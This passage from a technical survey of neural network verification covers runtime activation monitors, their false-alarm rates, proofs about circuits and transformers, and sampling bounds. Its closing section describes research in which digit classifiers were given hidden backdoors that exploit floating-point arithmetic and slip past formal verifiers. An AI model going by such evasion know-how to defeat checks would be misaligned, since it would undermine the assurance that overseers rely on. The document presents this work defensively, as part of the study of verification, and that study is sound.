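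Such a monitor can warn about trivial changes. In the toy network, the input (1, −0.95) turns N₁₂ on with an activation of 0.05. If the monitor stores "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on" and allows no differences, it will warn about the nearly identical input (1, −1.05) because that input turns N₁₂ off.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) addresses this with the same kind of reasoning that verifiers use. For each training input, the method computes bounds on the activations that small changes to the input can produce, and the monitor accepts everything within those bounds. This guarantees that inputs close enough to the training data cause no false alarm. In the example, the method would leave N₁₂ free.

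In a laboratory test with a network that computes waypoints from pictures, the change cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of pictures. The monitor still detected about as many unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track. At 30 pictures a second, that is a false alarm about every 27 seconds instead of every five. Some other monitors in the test had no false alarms, but they rarely gave any warnings.

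The guarantee is only that the monitor raises no false alarms near known data. The monitor may still miss an unfamiliar picture, and the network's answer may be wrong even when the monitor raises no alarm.

### Returning an answer early

A layer rule can also save time while the network runs. If a rule at layer k implies class 5 and an input's activations match it, the program can return 5 and skip the remaining layers. If no rule matches, the network continues as usual.

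Skipping layers based on a proved rule does not reduce accuracy, because the skipped layers would have given the same answer. But the program must check everything the proof assumed. If the proof covers only activations inside a certain box, as in the 2025 version of Prophecy, the program must check that the activations are inside that box as well as that they match the rule.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues tested early exit on an accurate digit classifier with eight hidden layers, using rules they had validated on data but not proved. They learned on/off rules at the first max-pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons, and scored them on 5,000 images. They kept the rules with accuracy above a chosen threshold, then measured the result on separate test data.

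At a threshold of 0.98, average running time fell by 22% and accuracy fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903. Errors rose from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images, an increase of about 70%.

The threshold helps explain the loss because it admits rules that are wrong almost 2% of the time, while the full network is wrong only 0.57% of the time. Rules with little support can also pass by chance.

Lowering the threshold saved more time but reduced accuracy further. Rules at the second max-pooling layer saved less time and lost less accuracy, because fewer layers remained to skip. The trial shows that early matches are common enough to save time, but not how much of the 22% saving would remain if only proved rules were used. Reluplex, the solver Gopinath and colleagues used at the time, could not handle this network's pooling layers.

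The shortened network satisfies its rules by construction. If it returns 5 whenever a rule for 5 matches, then "this pattern implies the answer 5" is true of it without any proof. This guarantee doesn't make the statement more useful, since the shortened network will return 5 for a matching input even when the original network would have correctly returned 3.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

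Some monitors try to predict directly whether the network's answer is right. A solver cannot prove this, so these monitors rely on statistics.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, compared three of them:

- SelfChecker learns how the activations of each class are distributed at each layer. It raises an alarm if most of the layers it consults point to a different class from the network's answer.
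- DeepInfer works backwards from a condition on the output to conditions on the input, then counts how many of these a new input violates.
- Prophecy learns a decision tree at each layer that separates right answers from wrong ones. The layers vote, and a tie counts as "uncertain".

The table gives results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 80% accuracy. The last column is a correlation between alarms and errors, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

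| Monitor | Wrong answers that raise an alarm | Right answers that raise an alarm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% | 0.68 |
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepInfer, as published | 89.5% | 26.6% | 0.63 |

Prophecy did badly at first because the network made few mistakes on its training data, which left the trees with few wrong answers to learn from. Training the trees on equal numbers of right and wrong answers raised the detection rate from 5% to 74%, but multiplied the false alarms by eight.

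Pinconschi and colleagues rank DeepInfer best on average, but their counts for it look wrong. By those counts, the classifier gave 4,401 wrong answers on the 10,000 test pictures, when it gave 1,955. Swapping the columns for correct alarms and false alarms corrects this total for the classifier and for all 29 smaller networks in the study. DeepInfer would then catch 76% of the classifier's wrong answers but raise an alarm on 49% of the right ones, and the correlation between alarms and wrong answers would be only 0.22.

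The SelfChecker results on the smaller networks, which work with tables such as bank records, have a similar problem. They imply that one network gave 538 wrong answers, when it gave 202. The SelfChecker result on CIFAR-10 has no such mismatch, and Pinconschi and colleagues closely reproduced its original figures.

The share of SelfChecker's alarms that are correct depends on how often the network fails. On CIFAR-10, 84% were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share would be only 18% on a network that is wrong 1% of the time. More accurate networks therefore need monitors with much lower false-alarm rates.

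Speed also matters because the check runs on every input. Prophecy used to search its list of rules one by one. Gopinath and colleagues now store the decision tree and follow a single path through it, which cut checking time by about 70% on average for image networks.

### From an alarm to a safe action

A monitor's warning doesn't make a car safe if the car has no safe way to respond. Cheng and colleagues describe the Audi network as a standby for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings. If the monitor raises a warning while the network is in control, the car needs a fallback other than these two systems.

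Whether that option is good enough depends on the whole car. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) approach this question with assume-guarantee reasoning in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. The method resembles splitting a proof at a hidden layer, except that it splits a system into its components. If one component guarantees a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the rest of the system guarantees A, then the whole system guarantees P.

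Their example is an automatic braking system that must stop the car within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The proof uses two contracts:

- The brakes and the vehicle stop the car within three seconds whenever the network's answer is "red".
- The network answers "red" for every picture in certain regions around known pictures of red lights.

An ordinary model checker can prove the first contract without analysing the network, and a network verifier can prove the second without a model of the brakes. Together, the two contracts imply the requirement, but only for pictures inside the proved regions. For all other pictures, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose runtime guards that trigger a fail-safe action.

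Suppose the fail-safe action is to brake, and the car stops within three seconds whenever the network answers "red" or the guard raises an alarm. The requirement then holds for every picture of a red light, provided that each region contains only lights of its own colour. A red light inside a red region leads to the answer "red", and one outside all regions leads to an alarm. The assumption about regions rules out the only other case, a red light inside a region for another colour.

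The network no longer has to be right on every input, but the car now brakes at every false alarm. These occur every 27 seconds, which would make the car undrivable. Waiting for several alarms in a row before braking would help, but it would use up part of the three seconds, so the brakes would have to satisfy a stricter contract.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more flexible response, the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects a problem. The paper also recommends that each learned component output "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that later components do not rely on an unreliable output. It is a research agenda and does not test the design.

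Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how alarms affect a whole system, an aircraft that taxis using TaxiNet. A picture raises an alarm when it matches a rule learned from pictures on which the network's estimate was off by more than one metre or five degrees. The system then takes another picture, and after ten alarms in a row it aborts to a fail-safe state.

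Of 11,108 pictures, 9,125 passed the guard. The network put the aircraft's heading in the right one of three classes for 76% of those, up from 70% without the guard. The guard is a fairly weak detector of wrong headings, since by the published counts it rejected 34% of them and 11% of the right ones.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested whether the guard still helps by replacing the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. They combined this table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. A model checker then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and the probability that it turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. The guard lowered both probabilities, and the system almost never aborted.

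The low abort rate depends on the questionable assumption that each new picture is an independent try with a 17.9% chance of failure. Under that assumption, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. Real pictures taken moments apart show the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so if a shadow causes one to fail, the next will probably fail too. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera tries again, but a real aircraft would keep rolling, guided by an outdated estimate of its position.

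## Larger models and transformers

Most of the networks described so far use ReLU neurons and pass all their information through one layer at a time. Today's language models are transformers, which usually do neither. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or small patches of a picture, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe each block of the network as two updates:

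H′ = H + Attention(H), and then H″ = H′ + MLP(H′).

H is the residual stream, a table that holds the numbers for all the tokens. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

### What changes in a transformer

Many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. GELU outputs −0.16 at z = −1 and −0.004 at z = −3, so a neuron with a negative input still affects the next layer and has no natural off state. Fixing the sign of every neuron no longer makes the network linear, and the theorem about closed patterns doesn't apply. Threshold rules and boxes can still be defined at a single layer, but a verifier can only prove things about them by enclosing each curve between straight lines and splitting the interval when the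 lines are too far apart.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies two more difficulties that come from attention, the softmax function and products of activations. For each pair of tokens, attention computes a score by multiplying numbers from one token by numbers from the other. A condition on a product can describe a region that isn't convex, even when the sign of each factor is known. For example, (5, 0.2) and (0.2, 5) both satisfy x₁·x₂ ≤ 1, but their midpoint (2.6, 2.6) doesn't, because its product is 6.76.

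Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and attention outputs a weighted average. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens carry the value 1, the average is always 1, but a verifier that bounds the two weights separately computes a range of 0.54 to 1.46.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this loss by computing the exact minimum of the weighted average over a box of scores. The minimum is always at a corner of the box, because raising one token's score with the others fixed moves the average steadily towards that token's value. However, the box still doesn't capture how the scores vary together.

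Normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's list of numbers from each number and divides by the list's standard deviation, so each normalised value depends on the whole list. For example, (1, 0, −1) becomes (1.22, 0, −1.22), while (1, 0, −10) becomes (0.81, 0.60, −1.41). Changing only the third number moves the second normalised value from 0 to 0.60. A pattern that leaves some neurons free may therefore only weakly constrain the normalised values of the neurons it fixes.

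The plus signs in the two updates are skip connections, which carry H past the attention and MLP layers unchanged. They affect where we can split a proof, because the composition rule requires the suffix to receive only the activations at the cut. Suppose a block computes m = ReLU(x − 1) and the next layer receives x + m. The rule "m off" fixes m at 0, but x, and therefore x + m, can still be any number up to 1.

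A cut between blocks must therefore include the whole residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the stream has 768 numbers per token, or 76,800 for a 100-token text. An ACAS Xu network has 50 at each layer. A cut inside the MLP must include the MLP's neurons as well as the stream. Even a complete cut covers only one run of the network, and a language model runs once for every token it generates.

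### Rules learned from CLIP

A decision tree can still learn rules from recorded activations. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2025 on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Given one caption for cars and one for trucks, CLIP classified 98.12% of 5,173 pictures correctly.

They recorded activations in the 18th layer of the image encoder for the 97 misclassified pictures and 400 correctly classified ones. This layer has 1,024 numbers for each of 257 tokens, or 263,168 per picture. Prophecy then took 81 seconds to learn rules that predict whether CLIP's answer is right. The counts in this table are based on a split of 348 training pictures and 149 test pictures, inferred from the published percentages.

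| Rule predicts that the answer is | Training pictures matched | Right on those | Test pictures matched | Right on those | Share of all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 277 | 100% | 103 | 69 (67.0%) | 67.1% |
| Incorrect | 21 | 100% | 11 | 4 (36.4%) | 32.9% |

The last column is the base rate, the precision we would expect from picking test pictures at random. The "correct" rule does no better, because it matches 69.0% of the pictures that CLIP classified correctly and 69.4% of those it got wrong. The "incorrect" rule found four mistakes among 11 pictures, where random picks would find 3.6 on average.

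The rules fit the training pictures perfectly because the tree had so many neurons to choose from. If every neuron were on or off at random, about one of 263,168 neurons would perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones on any given 18 pictures, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144. A tree can also choose thresholds and combine neurons, so it can fit many more pictures by chance. A support of 277 would be strong evidence for a rule chosen in advance, but the algorithm chose this rule because it fitted those 277 pictures.

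In a second experiment, Gopinath and colleagues learned separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly classified cars and correctly classified trucks were each right on 59% of the test pictures they matched. Each of these groups makes up only 34% of the test pictures, so the rules contain some information, but it may only be about which vehicle is in the picture. Trusting CLIP's label would work better than either rule, since 64% of the test pictures that CLIP labels "car" are correctly classified cars, and 70% of those it labels "truck" are correctly classified trucks.

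Gopinath and colleagues write that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind CLIP's behaviour. The test results don't support this, though a much larger set of mistakes might. As with the VGG-19 patterns, they report no proof, and a solver could not check the property "the answer is right" anyway. The layer also doesn't contain all the information passed to later layers. It holds the normalised values that enter the MLP, while the skip connection carries the original values around the MLP, including each token's mean and spread.

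### Circuits with provable guarantees

Many researchers who study the inside of transformers look for circuits instead of activation patterns. A circuit is a part of the network thought to be responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by running the network on sample inputs with every component outside the circuit fixed at some value, such as zero or the component's average. They call this patching, and the circuit passes if the output barely changes.

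In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with proofs. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- Input robustness: for every input in given balls around known data points, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output. The components outside the circuit stay at fixed values.
- Patching robustness: for each of several known inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output, whatever values the outside components take. These values can be any that the components produce together on some input in a given region.

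In the toy network, for example, the circuit that contains only N₁₁ and N₂₁, with the other two neurons fixed at 0, is input-robust with δ = 0.1 on the square where x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −1 and −0.5. N₂₂ is always off on this square, so fixing it at 0 changes nothing. N₁₂ is at most 0.5 and its weight into N₂₁ is −0.2, so fixing it at 0 changes each score by at most 0.1. The circuit can be wrong outside the square. At (4, 3), it gives class 1, but the full network gives class 2.

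To prove such a bound on a real network, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feed both the same input. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then bounds the difference between their outputs. To prove patching robustness, they also run the full network on a second input, which supplies the values for the components outside the circuit.

The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. This resembles Coarsen, which is reliable because fixing more neurons never invalidates a pattern. Circuits lack this property, since adding a component can make a circuit worse. Suppose one component gives the right output and two others cancel each other. The first works alone and all three work together, but the first plus only one of the others does not. The search can therefore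 end up keeping all three, even though the first is enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the verifier can avoid this problem by checking both guarantees together, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of activations from different inputs also counts as possible. The second condition can easily fail. For example, in the toy variant where N₁₁ and N₁₂ receive opposite values, either neuron can be on but never both. The verifier would then have to allow a larger set of patched values, such as a box that includes the impossible mixtures.

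The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof for input robustness. Sizes are the average number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the other three.

| Data | Size, sampling | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
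| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the balls around the data points. The proved circuits are all robust by construction and only slightly larger. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with the usual fixed values passed the check for patching robustness, and the search with proofs took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. All the networks were small image models from the verification literature, and none was a transformer.

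A circuit guarantee means that certain components are enough to reproduce the output approximately, whatever that output is. This differs from a layer property, which links certain activations to a particular answer. The guarantee concerns a modified network and holds only near the chosen data points.

A guarantee about the circuit can still help to prove one about the full network. If the circuit's top class leads every other class by more than 2δ throughout the region, the full network must give the same answer there. In the toy example, the circuit's lead is at least 1 and 2δ is 0.2, so the full network's answer is also class 1. But the verifier must first analyse the full network to establish δ, so this saves time only when there are many questions about the same region.

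### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can also make a proof about the whole network shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each of the 151 models has a single attention layer and no MLP or normalisation, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

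There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so the simplest proof of a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them. The shorter proofs rely on how the model finds the largest number, which hardly depends on the order of the numbers. The attention weight on a number is about 3.4 times the weight on the number one below it, and attention then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Even if the other three numbers are all one less than the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the weight.

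Because attention outputs a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. For the input (50, 10, 20, 30), it is enough to check inputs that keep the 50 and the final 30 and fill the other places using only one other number from the list, such as (50, 10, 10, 30) and (50, 20, 20, 30), assuming the worst order. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Even shorter proofs approximate parts of the model and use the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out.

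| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic proof | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic proof without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. The next step shortens the proof by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

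Adding the separate minimums of two quantities can give a loose bound because, as with boxes, it ignores how the quantities vary together. The averaging trick in the last two rows addresses this. Suppose one part of a score is 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another part is 10 in case A and 0 in case B. The total is always 10, but the separate minimums add up to 0. If we first move the second part's average for each case into the first part, the bound becomes 10, which is the true minimum.

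Each proof concerns accuracy over all possible inputs, weighted equally. This goes beyond local robustness, but it is feasible here because there are few possible inputs and everyone agrees on the right answers.

### The part that no explanation covers

An explanation of a trained model is never complete, and a proof has to bound what the explanation leaves out. In these models, the rule that larger numbers get more weight explains almost all of the matrix that sets the attention scores. The matrix's main component is about 620 times as large as the next. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

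A similar calculation shows why depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after each layer by

(error after this layer) ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error),

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. If the errors merely added up, it would be 0.1. Real errors often partly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can explain why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

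Another obstacle is that researchers have had to write each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to remove it with a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one short list of features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

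Part of the error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction, which should make later proofs tighter.

Other follow-ups still use small models. According to the same paper, Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, which generalise addition and multiplication, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging explanations, because a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound.

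The results of Gross and colleagues suggest some caution about this use. In one version of their proof, they approximated the direct path from the last number to the output. A careful bound on the remainder gave a proved accuracy of 63.3%, and a cruder one gave 0.0003%. The models and the explanation were the same, so a weak bound may mean only that nobody has found the right inequality.

### The distance to frontier language models

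Ladner and Althoff come closest to verifying the language models people use, although they check one layer at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a model using features a person can label. One type imitates an MLP, and another reconstructs the residual stream. A verifier bounds the largest difference between the replacement and the original over a region of the layer's activations.

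Most of their results are for GPT-2. For the replacement of its residual stream at layer 1, they typically proved that no number is off by more than 1, which is about as much as rewording the input changes the stream itself. The bounds are larger in later layers, and attacks find larger errors there too, so loose verification isn't the only cause. Retraining one replacement for provability cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changes.

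These proofs cover only the second half of a split proof. Ladner and Althoff build each region around the activations of sample rewordings, because current verifiers can't propagate a full set of rewordings through the model. Nobody has shown that every allowed rewording lands inside the region. Ladner and Althoff propose a chain of boxes, one for each block, like the one Cheng and Yan used for the model car. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions they can currently handle are about five times too small for this chain.

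A complete chain would show that the replacement networks match GPT-2 on rewordings of one sentence, but it would not by itself show that GPT-2 answers any of them acceptably. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

Ladner and Althoff also checked replacement networks for four models with one to two billion parameters, again layer by layer. Verifiers still leave many questions unanswered about whole transformers with about 70,000 parameters, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million and frontier models are far larger. No one has yet proved a property of a frontier language model's hidden layers that holds for the whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift at Anthropic towards monitors that inspect a model's internal activations, which come without proofs.

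## What the guarantees say about the whole network

A proved layer property guarantees the postcondition B only for inputs whose activations satisfy the condition σ. Its implications for the whole network depend on how much we know about which inputs satisfy σ.

| Evidence | Inputs covered | Assumption left over | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer property alone | Every input whose activations satisfy σ | The inputs of interest satisfy σ | A bad output from an input that doesn't satisfy σ |
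| Layer property and a proof that A implies σ | Every input in A | The inputs the network meets lie in A | A bad output from an input outside A, such as an aircraft faster than the proved range |
| Layer property and a sample of inputs that all satisfy σ | All but a small share of inputs like those in the sample, with a stated confidence | Future inputs come from the same source as the sample | Bad outputs from inputs that don't satisfy σ. A few are compatible with the guarantee, but many would show that the assumption is false |

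All three rows also depend on the assumptions that the verifier made no mistake and that the deployed network computes the same function the verifier analysed. If an input satisfies σ and its output violates B, at least one of these assumptions is false.

The layer property alone doesn't guarantee a good output for any particular input, because σ may exclude every input of interest. But a runtime monitor can check whether the proof applies to each input.

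### Coverage

Gopinath and colleagues define a pattern's support as the probability that an input from a given distribution satisfies the pattern. Counting data points only estimates this probability. If a pattern that implies a safety requirement has 80% support, the network meets the requirement on at least 80% of inputs from that distribution. Where a proof isn't feasible, they suggest a statistical version of the implication, in which at least a share τ of the matching inputs meet the requirement. If τ is 95% and support is still 80%, the guarantee falls to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76% of inputs.

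A region's volume is a different measure from its support. In the toy network, the wedge where both first-layer neurons are on and both second-layer neurons are off spans 10.5 of the 360 degrees around the origin, so it fills 3% of any disc centred there. If most inputs in practice are close to (2, 1), the wedge could still have a support of 90%. For pictures, the two measures can be almost unrelated. A picture whose pixels have random brightness nearly always looks like static, so a region could fill almost the whole space of 784-pixel pictures without containing a legible digit. Volume is easier to interpret for the five physical inputs of ACAS Xu, but it weights rare and common encounters equally.

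Support figures also depend on where the data came from. The best pattern on ACAS Xu matched 109,417 of 384,221 known inputs, or 28%. It covers 28% of real encounters only if the known inputs are representative of them.

Proved patterns guarantee nothing about inputs outside all of them, such as the known aircraft encounters that the layer-5 pattern missed in two of the three split proofs. Adding patterns may extend the coverage only slowly. The 3,600 closed patterns that Gopinath and colleagues proved for ACAS Xu came from 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per pattern.

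To show that several patterns together cover a region A, we can use a solver to search for an input in A that satisfies none of them. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the patterns' properties together prove that A implies B. This search can be hard because an input fails to satisfy a pattern if it violates any one of its conditions. With ten patterns of 30 conditions each, there are 30¹⁰ (about 590 trillion) ways to pick one condition to violate from each pattern, although a solver can usually rule out many at once.

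In the toy network, "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" implies class 1 and "N₂₁ off, N₂₂ on" implies class 2. These two patterns don't cover the whole plane, which the solver would show by returning an input such as (−1, 0), where both neurons are off and the scores tie. Such inputs make up 28% of the plane.

### Patterns that no input satisfies

If no input satisfies a pattern, the pattern implies every postcondition, as "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ on" did in the toy network. A verifier can correctly report "proved" for such a pattern, but the proof is vacuous.

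For example, if N₂₁ is at least 2 and N₂₂ is between 0.5 and 1, then y₁ = N₂₁ − N₂₂ is at least 1, so a solver can prove from the suffix alone that the answer is class 1. But no input turns both neurons on, so this property covers no inputs.

We can test for this in two steps:

1. Run the network on known inputs. If any of them satisfies the pattern, the property is not vacuous.
2. If none does, drop the postcondition and ask a solver for any input that satisfies the pattern. If it finds one, the property is not vacuous. If it proves that none exists, the property is vacuous.

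The second step has to include the prefix. In the example, a solver that analysed only the suffix might return the activation vector (2, 0.5), which no input produces.

The test also has to include every other assumption in the proof. For example, the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" is not vacuous by itself, but it becomes vacuous if the proof covers only inputs with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, because N₁₂ is always on for those inputs.

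Patterns learned from data pass the first step automatically, since at least one data point supports them. The risk is greater when someone writes a condition by hand or combines a learned pattern with a new input region.

### A bound from samples

Suppose a verifier has proved that every activation vector in a region R leads to B. Developers then run the network on n new inputs, and all of them produce activations in R. The developers can use this result to bound how often future inputs will produce activations outside R.

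Let p be the unknown probability that an input's activations fall outside R. If the samples are independent, the probability that all n land inside is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be less than δ. So when all n samples land inside, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(20) is about 3, so p is at most about 3 in 10,000. An output can violate B only if the activations leave R, so the same limit applies to how often the network violates B. If one of the 10,000 samples leaves R, the limit rises to 4.7 in 10,000, and if two do, it rises to 6.3 in 10,000.

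The Audi proof needs another term, γ, the share of all pictures that show a right bend the concept classifier misses. An unsafe output on a right bend can occur only if the activations leave R or the classifier misses the bend, so its rate is at most p + γ. If p is at most 0.03% and γ is 1%, the bound is 1.03%. More unlabeled samples would hardly lower this bound.

If developers can check the postcondition B on any output, the proof does not improve the rate. They could check B directly on the same 10,000 outputs, and if none violated it, the same formula would give the same limit. The proof also shows that every violation has activations outside R, where a runtime monitor can detect it.

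The samples must not be the ones developers used to fit R, because those lie inside R by construction. Suppose we set a neuron's interval to the lowest and highest values it takes on 10,000 pictures. None of these pictures can fall outside, so the formula would again give 3 in 10,000. But a new picture has up to a 2 in 10,001 chance of producing the highest or lowest value of all 10,001, which would put it outside the interval. With 200 neurons, the chance that at least one value falls outside its interval could be as high as 4%, more than 100 times the claimed rate. For the same reason, developers who enlarge R to include a sample that fell outside need a new set of samples as well as a new proof.

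The samples also have to be independent. At 30 pictures a second, a camera collects 10,000 in under six minutes, but they all show the same road in the same weather.

Even a correct bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the samples. Suppose the developers sampled only dry roads, and 5% of later driving takes place in snow, which always pushes the activations outside R. Then p is at least 5%, however many samples they took. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Even if only 3 in 10,000 ordinary pictures produce activations outside R, a small change to almost any picture might push its activations outside.

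The layer property holds despite both problems, because activations inside R still lead to B. Snow or an attacker can cause a violation only by pushing the activations outside R, which triggers the monitor's warning.

A smaller R makes the suffix proof easier but causes more warnings. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so restrictive that every input triggers a warning, which makes the monitored network safe but useless. In the terms used here, R contains no activations that the network can produce, so the layer property is vacuous. Sampling would reveal this immediately, because every sample's activations would fall outside R.

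### One postcondition at a time

A proof that R leads to one postcondition doesn't show that it leads to another. In the toy network, the pattern "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off" implies class 1. But it doesn't imply that y₁ is at least 0.5, because (0.1, −0.1) satisfies the pattern and gives y₁ = 0.1.

Inputs that share a pattern have only the states of the fixed neurons in common. Their activation values and the states of the free neurons can differ. If two inputs produced the same activations across the whole layer, their outputs would be identical, so every postcondition would hold for both or neither. But a pattern or a box groups many different activation vectors, and the proof shows only that they agree on B.

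The result also holds for anything that B implies. "The answer is 5" implies "the answer is not 3", but it doesn't imply that 5 scores much higher than the other digits or that 6 comes second. "The answer is 1" also doesn't imply that the picture shows a 1, as the misread 7 in an earlier section shows.

The Audi network outputs both a waypoint and an orientation, so a region that is safe for the waypoint needs another proof for the orientation. It doesn't need new samples, because p depends only on R and the inputs. Developers can therefore use the same region, monitor and samples for several postconditions, as long as the verifier can prove each of them for all of R.

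### Rounding

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of additions in a network can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the network processes together.

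*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built versions of a digit classifier with hidden backdoors triggered by the way a computer carries out its arithmetic. On the same GPU with the same library, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

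Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on these networks. All ten detected the simplest backdoor that depends on the order of additions but missed the hardest one, which none of the eight computing environments in the study triggered. All ten also missed a backdoor that depends on numerical precision, which did work in practice.

These attacks require control over the network's weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier it used has a formal proof of correctness, calculates in exact fractions, and approves an image if the top score's lead is too large for any allowed change to erase. Rounding in the network still led to false approvals, but on three ordinary image classifiers these involved changes of at most about 0.000002. At the standard limits on the size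 of a change (radii between 0.141 and 0.3), a search found no false approvals among the test images.

Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers had to cancel. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the approvals, depending on the data set. Rounding therefore seems a small risk for these networks with ordinary weights, but a serious one if the weights come from someone untrustworthy.

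Murray's paper handles this by bounding the rounding error over the whole region and requiring a correspondingly larger lead. We could do the same for a layer property. Suppose the top score leads by at least m everywhere in R, and rounding in the suffix changes no score by more than e. If m is greater than 2e, the deployed suffix gives the same answer as the exact one.

A monitor reads the activations that the deployed prefix computes, so rounding in the prefix doesn't affect the guarantee for monitored inputs, provided the suffix receives the same numbers. Without a monitor, the proof that A implies σ must also allow for rounding in the prefix.

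Another approach is to verify the network as a floating-point program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general software verifiers on 912 such problems. One verifier, ESBMC, answered 162 correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. Another, CBMC, answered 371 correctly and 121 wrongly. Giving it models of the mathematical functions from a standard C library reduced the wrong answers to 25. Software verifiers can't yet replace ordinary neural network verifiers. Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

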